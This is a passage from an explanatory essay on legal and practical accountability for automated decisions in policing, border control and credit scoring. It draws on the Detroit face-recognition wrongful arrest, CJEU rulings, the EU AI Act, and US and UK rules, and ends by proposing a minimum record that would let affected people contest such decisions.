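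- **The witness had seen only the video.** According to Williams's later lawsuit, the request for an arrest warrant didn't make this clear to the magistrate.
- **The line-up repeated the software's comparison.** Face recognition picks out people who look like the person in the image. Someone who knows only that image will probably pick the same lookalike, so her choice added very little evidence. This is the double counting that can also happen with a score and a sandbox result.
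- **Williams had an alibi.** He had been driving home from work at the time of the theft, but the police hadn't checked.

A single sentence about the witness might have prevented the arrest, and nobody needed a full explanation of the face recognition model to correct the mistake. But a record of this one case couldn't show whether the software was wrong more often about Black people such as Williams. Showing that would require error rates for each group over many searches.

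In 2024 the city settled the lawsuit for $300,000. It also agreed that police would no longer arrest people solely because of a face recognition match, or because of a line-up that came straight from one.

### What the EU's highest court requires

Three recent judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) deal with accounts of automated decisions, the first in security and the other two in credit.

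The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerns a directive under which airlines send a national passenger unit booking data on every passenger flying into or out of the EU. The unit compares the data with watch lists and with "pre-determined criteria" for terrorism and serious crime. If the computer finds a match, a staff member must review it before the unit passes the passenger's name to the police or another authority.

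In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people the computer flagged were wrong matches. At most 17% of the alerts passed review, roughly twice the share of real ones in the mail example. That figure depends on the reviewers' judgement, and it doesn't show how many of the remaining passengers had done anything wrong. The judges accepted the error rate on the condition that the human review works properly, which is a lot to ask of reviewers given the experiments on over-reliance. Van Gerwen and colleagues also list research on a "false sense of validation", in which people act on less complete information because they think a human is in the loop.

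The judges ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weights of those criteria, without human intervention or review. Their second reason was that AI's opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court.

It isn't clear how far this ban goes. A post on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, calls the passage ambiguous and suggests that agencies may use machine learning to set the criteria only under very strict conditions. The 500 trees in the invoice example don't change after training, so the wording of the ban may not cover a border model of the same kind, but the point about opacity does. If a program learned a short list of rules from data, and officials then read and approved it, the list would be much more likely to be allowed.

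Reviewers need objective criteria of their own, and they may not pass on a match if they find nothing that supports a reasonable suspicion. The unit must document all the processing, including the human review. Beyond that, different people are entitled to different accounts:

- **The passenger** must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authority doesn't necessarily have to show her the criteria at that stage.
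- **The court** must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applies them. In court the passenger may examine these too, except where State security is at risk.

The passenger therefore doesn't get a full explanation at first. The court gets the evidence and something close to a readable rule, but the judgment doesn't require a trace of every calculation.

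The second case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned whose decision it is when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts, and banks used the result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The judges held that SCHUFA's score was itself such a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

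According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the score's weight was particularly significant because a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If the bank were the only decision-maker, customers could demand reasons only from the bank, which may not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Article 22 restriction is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

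This ruling mainly settles who owes an explanation, not how full it must be. It also suggests a useful way to test human review, by measuring how often reviewers depart from the output. The passenger units rejected at least five out of six matches, so their review clearly made a difference. If officers at a border desk refused nearly everyone with a high score, it would be hard to say they were making the decisions.

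The principle predates its application to machine learning. In a speech on automated decisions, Biltgen (2024) cites Commission v Spain, a 2006 case about two Algerian men married to Spanish citizens. Spain had refused them entry or visas only because another country had listed them in a shared police database. The judges held that Spain should first have checked whether the men posed a genuine and serious threat.

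The third judgment, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), deals most fully with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found that she wasn't creditworthy. The firm that ran the check told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this account was false, because the check the phone company relied on had given the opposite result.

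An expert appointed by that court wanted the firm to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the account.

The CJEU held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and a system's complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

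This judgment, too, requires less than a full explanation, but a trace alone is not enough. The words "actually applied" matter because a short, clear account can be false. If the firm claims the details are trade secrets, it must show them to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much CK may see. National law can't rule out access to trade secrets in advance.

The GDPR doesn't cover police work against crime. A separate directive restricts automated decisions in that work, but it doesn't include the right to information about a system's logic that CK relied on. The judgment in CK's case is therefore at most a guide for police analysts.

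### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for police work, migration and border control. A malware classifier for a company's mail does not usually count as high-risk.

Under the Act, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it and it logs events automatically. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. They are also expected to stay aware of automation bias, although the email experiment gives little reason to think that awareness is enough.

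For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule where it would be disproportionate. A second check would add little if both people compared the same blurred still with the same photo.

If an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation need not be complete, and other laws can restrict the right to ask for it.

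Systems used only for national security fall outside the Act, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. A secret service therefore has none of these duties when it uses its own risk model for national security. If the police use the same model against ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

Most duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect six days earlier, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as policing and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the same list, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027 either. Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

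### American and British rules

The United States has no single equivalent of the AI Act. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects, train the staff who use it, and offer the people affected human review and an appeal where appropriate. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, which is close to the European "draws strongly" test. The memorandum excludes national security systems. It also doesn't bind city and state police, so the rules that followed Williams's arrest came from a lawsuit and cover one city.

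The ODNI standards discussed earlier require American intelligence analysts to describe their sources and uncertainty to the officials they report to. A person on a watch list usually gets much less. After a court found the complaints procedure for the No Fly List inadequate in 2014, the government began telling American citizens and permanent residents who filed complaints whether they were on the list. It may also give them an unclassified summary of the reasons. Foreign travellers generally get neither confirmation of their status nor a summary.

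In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a police decision as automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement. If the decision is significant, the person affected can ask for human intervention and contest it. The police can withhold these safeguards to protect an investigation or national security, but must then have a person reconsider the decision.

In 2020 Britain's Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force hadn't done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges accepted that the manufacturer might want to keep the details confidential, but held that this didn't release the force from its own legal duty.

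Under the Data Protection Act 2018, a person can ask an intelligence service for the reasoning behind its data processing if the service has applied the results to them. The service can refuse if national security requires it. The person can also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret evidence, but if they lose, they may learn only that the tribunal made no finding in their favour.

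The British right to reasons is wider than anything the American rules offer, but the national security exemption could remove most of its value. The American summary is narrow and applies to only one list, but it gives some people a reason they can try to rebut.

### Different accounts for different audiences

The analyst's written account, with its evidence, unknowns and revisions, is a good start for a supervisor. Other audiences need different things:

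| Audience | Main question | What it needs | What it can usually do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Did the analyst reach the decision properly? | Evidence on both sides, unknowns, checks made | How the model works in detail |
| Secret-service oversight body | Does the service use the system lawfully across all cases? | Error rates, thresholds, results by group, access to secret files | A simple explanation of each case |
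| Court | Was this decision lawful? | All grounds and evidence, the criteria, and how the program applied them | A trace, unless the parties dispute the calculation |
| Affected person | What should she challenge, and where? | Her data, the main grounds, what would have changed the result, how to appeal | Other people's data and, in some security cases, secret sources |

An oversight body can find a pattern that no single case reveals. In the Netherlands, a committee called CTIVD investigates whether the two intelligence services act lawfully. Van Gerwen and colleagues mention its 2022 report on the interception of cable traffic, which found that the services had not sufficiently met their duty of care. Data protection authorities can do similar work outside the secret services. According to a second post on Verfassungsblog (2023), the Dutch authority questioned whether the foreign ministry's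 profiling of visa applicants was proportionate and whether it might discriminate.

Oversight bodies depend on what the services record. If nobody wrote down how uncertain an analyst's sources were, they have to use that incomplete account to judge whether an intervention was proportionate.

Courts can usually reverse a decision, but they see only the cases that people bring. The traveller knows facts about herself that nobody else has, such as how she paid for her ticket, but she can't see whether the system flags people like her more often. An account given to one party therefore can't replace the accounts owed to the others. A supervisor's approval doesn't help a traveller who doesn't know what to rebut, and an oversight body can't learn from a letter to her that 91% of the alerts are false.

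### Whether a partial account can be enough

Bovens's definition requires an actor to explain and justify its conduct and to answer the forum's questions, but not to tell the forum everything. In Detroit, a few true sentences would have been more useful than disclosure of the whole face recognition model. The CJEU rejected a description of every step because it wouldn't help the person understand the decision.

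An agency can also justify a decision without explaining the score. If the score only leads officers to search a bag, and they find forged passports, the passports justify the arrest. Passenger data reviewers likewise have to find grounds for reasonable suspicion before they pass on a name. Robbins, who thinks machines shouldn't make decisions that need explaining, wants agencies to be open about the training data, the expected inputs, the possible outputs, the purpose, and the limits within which the system should operate. An agency can publish much of this without understanding every weight in the model.

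But whoever gives a partial account also chooses what to leave out. The credit firm's account to CK was short and easy to understand, but apparently untrue. The traveller in the earlier example, who had paid by card, couldn't rebut factors that nobody had named. The forged passports justify that arrest but not the way the agency chose whom to search, because if the model sends officers mostly to one group's bags, they will find most of the forged passports there. Cooper and colleagues add that transparency is necessary for accountability but doesn't guarantee it, since someone must also have the power to demand answers.

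The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Few critics want the traveller to receive 500 decision trees, and few defenders would let the agency alone decide what she may know. They disagree mostly about what should happen when part of the account is secret or unknown to anyone.

Secret and unknown parts of an account need different treatment. If the agency has a good reason for secrecy, an independent court or oversight body should see what the traveller can't. If nobody knows why the score was high, the agency has no explanation to give the court either. It could still act on the other evidence, but it shouldn't count the unexplained part of the score against the traveller, because the agency chose the system and she has no way to fill the gap. Under these two conditions, a partial account can be enough to hold the agency accountable for an individual decision. Accountability for the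 system as a whole also requires error rates and a design record that an outsider can inspect.

### The minimum record

An outsider who wants to contest a decision at a border or police desk needs at least these items:

| Record | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Who decided, when, on what legal ground, and who can reverse it | Find the right office and the deadline |
| The data about the person, as the model received them, with their sources | Correct a wrong fact, such as cash instead of card |
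| Model version, score, threshold and any rules applied afterwards | Rerun the case |
| How often alerts with that score prove right, how anyone knows, and any warning that the case was unlike the training data | Judge how much the score was worth |
| Evidence for and against, who supplied it, and whether it overlaps with the score | Find double counting, or a witness who saw only the video |
| At least one tested statement of what would have changed the result | Challenge the decision with a fact |
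| What nobody knows, what the agency withheld and why, and who may see it | Ask a court or oversight body to look |

The agency has to keep the model and the inputs as well as the paperwork, because otherwise nobody can test whether the stated reasons are true. It can leave properly secret items out of the traveller's copy, but it should state there that they exist.

The tested statement for the traveller could be the one suggested earlier, that she would not have been stopped if she had paid by card. If no single change would have lowered the score, the agency should record the combinations of changes it tried.

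An agency should also keep the record until the time for complaints and appeals has passed, counted from the day the person affected learns of the decision. Police arrested Williams 15 months after the theft, and his lawsuit ended more than four years after that. An agency that deleted its logs after the AI Act's minimum of six months could have lost the search results before he knew he was a suspect.

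The mail desk needs much less. If the company keeps the invoice, the score and the analyst's note, the supplier can phone, explain the new billing tool and ask someone to test the file again.
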